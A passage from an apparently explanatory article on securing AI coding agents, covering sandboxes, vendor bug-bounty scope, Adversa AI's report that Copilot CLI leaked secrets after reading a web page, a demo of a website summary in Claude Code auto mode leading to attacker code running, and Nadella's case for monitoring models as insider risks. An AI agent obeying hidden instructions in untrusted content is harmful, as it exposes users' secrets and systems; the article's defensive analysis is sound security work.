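Remote sessions also leave fewer stray keys, provided developers don't copy their own into them. But they can still have very wide access, as OpenAI's cloud version of Codex does by default on a private network connected through Tailscale. According to Heaton, Tailscale advises customers to give the agent its own labelled identity, so that the network applies rules written for the agent instead of giving it the access of whoever created its key.

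Vendors are making laptops easier to control. On 7 October, GitHub (2026) made a local sandbox for Copilot generally available on Windows, macOS and Linux. A company can require it through managed settings, and its limits can cover Git credentials and, where supported, local MCP servers. The company would still have to check that the sandbox works on each type of laptop.

Remote sessions look like the better place for this company to start unattended work, because the security team can test one image and discard each session afterwards. Laptops make more sense for work that needs local equipment or a developer's constant attention. The choice barely affects the risk to production. Code from either kind of session needs the same review before deployment if the session can push to a pipeline that deploys automatically.

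### When a vendor says it isn't a vulnerability

The two options also differ in what a vendor will accept responsibility for. GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, accepts reports that its remote Copilot coding agent reached a repository, secret or network resource outside the one it was assigned to. It also accepts reports that the agent's changes reached a protected branch without the required review.

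GitHub promises much less when an agent uses a developer's own access. Its MCP server, for example, can reach whatever the developer can. A vulnerability report about the server qualifies only if the server returns data or performs an action that the developer's token should not allow.

This distinction helps explain why GitHub rejected Adversa AI's October report that Copilot CLI could leak secrets after reading a web page. According to Heaton, GitHub rejected it because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Under GitHub's programme rules, which follow the same reasoning, a report that untrusted text influenced Copilot qualifies only if it shows a concrete security effect, such as gaining extra privileges, exposing another repository's data or acting without a confirmation that GitHub requires.

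Adversa's agent was running in a mode that doesn't stop for confirmation, and it used only the access it already had. The agent arguably broke no limit that GitHub had promised to enforce.

Adversa's best counterargument is that the user had limited choice. Some models refused the attack, but when Copilot picks the model automatically, Adversa says the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one is handling the session. GitHub's rules state that "Copilot proposes; you decide", but a developer in this mode cannot decide on individual steps.

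A vendor can't promise that a model will never follow hidden instructions, and a bounty programme that paid for every example would keep receiving more. But a developer who turns off approval prompts wants fewer interruptions, and probably doesn't expect the agent to leak the company's secrets after reading a web page. GitHub could reduce that risk with safer defaults, even if it has no obligation to pay bounties.

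On 26 August, the security blog Embrace The Red showed that asking Claude Code to summarise a website in auto mode could end with an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* argues that a classifier is a filter and was never meant to be the boundary protecting a company's systems, so it is a mistake to ask why auto mode's classifier missed the attack.

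The result still matters for judging the classifier, because Trajectory Labs had recorded no successful attacks on auto mode a month earlier. One successful demonstration can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a benchmark with no successful attacks doesn't guarantee that none will succeed. Convective, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, recommends checking the sandbox settings first.

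Vendors have been more willing to fix flaws that break a limit they promised to enforce. Anthropic, for example, fixed the flaws that let a project's code run before the developer had trusted the folder. Before a rollout, a CISO can ask the vendor to state in writing which limits it promises to enforce, and whose failures it will fix as vulnerabilities. The company is responsible for controlling anything outside that list, which may still be dangerous even if the vendor doesn't call it a vulnerability.

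### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026), Nadella also writes that an organisation using a model has final responsibility for what the model does on its behalf, regardless of the provider's assurances. Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

An insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will harm the organisation, whether on purpose, by mistake or because an attacker has taken over their account. Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, not that models are malicious. He also argues that companies already know how to limit the harm. They give each person an identity, restrict privileges, log activity and separate systems.

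He adds that nobody can reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. He says companies should be able to read a model's written reasoning but shouldn't depend on it, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Using one model to watch another helps, but can produce what he calls "nested black boxes". The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore be outside the model.

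Several of his seven principles match the questions above. He says a company should set its own limits on access, keep tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, test the whole system continually and be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. He also wants the evidence about a model's behaviour to be independent of that model. Auto mode only partly meets this principle, because a second model makes the decision but the same vendor supplies both.

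Two other principles go beyond the eight questions. The first is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. For coding agents, this could mean having another vendor's model review a change, although both models may make the same mistake. The second is that incidents should be disclosed promptly, including which controls failed and any technical details that change how agents behave while running. A company investigating a leak through Copilot would then presumably need to know which model the automatic setting had picked.

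The six agencies warn that rules designed for people don't always work for agents, which can act faster than anyone can monitor and may respond differently to identical prompts. An employee may also hold back for fear of being caught or dismissed, and a company can't count on that with a model. Using the emergency brake while an agent is halfway through changing a database could leave the database in a worse state than either finishing the change or never starting it, so the company needs a tested way to reverse partial work.

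Microsoft sells identity, logging and security products, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the argument doesn't depend on companies buying them, and some of its requirements apply to Microsoft's own products.

Nadella said again in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares this with the register many organisations keep of who may approve spending or sign contracts. He asks how many of a company's agents would appear on such a register today. A CISO could ask the same question in a review, with a named person responsible for each entry.
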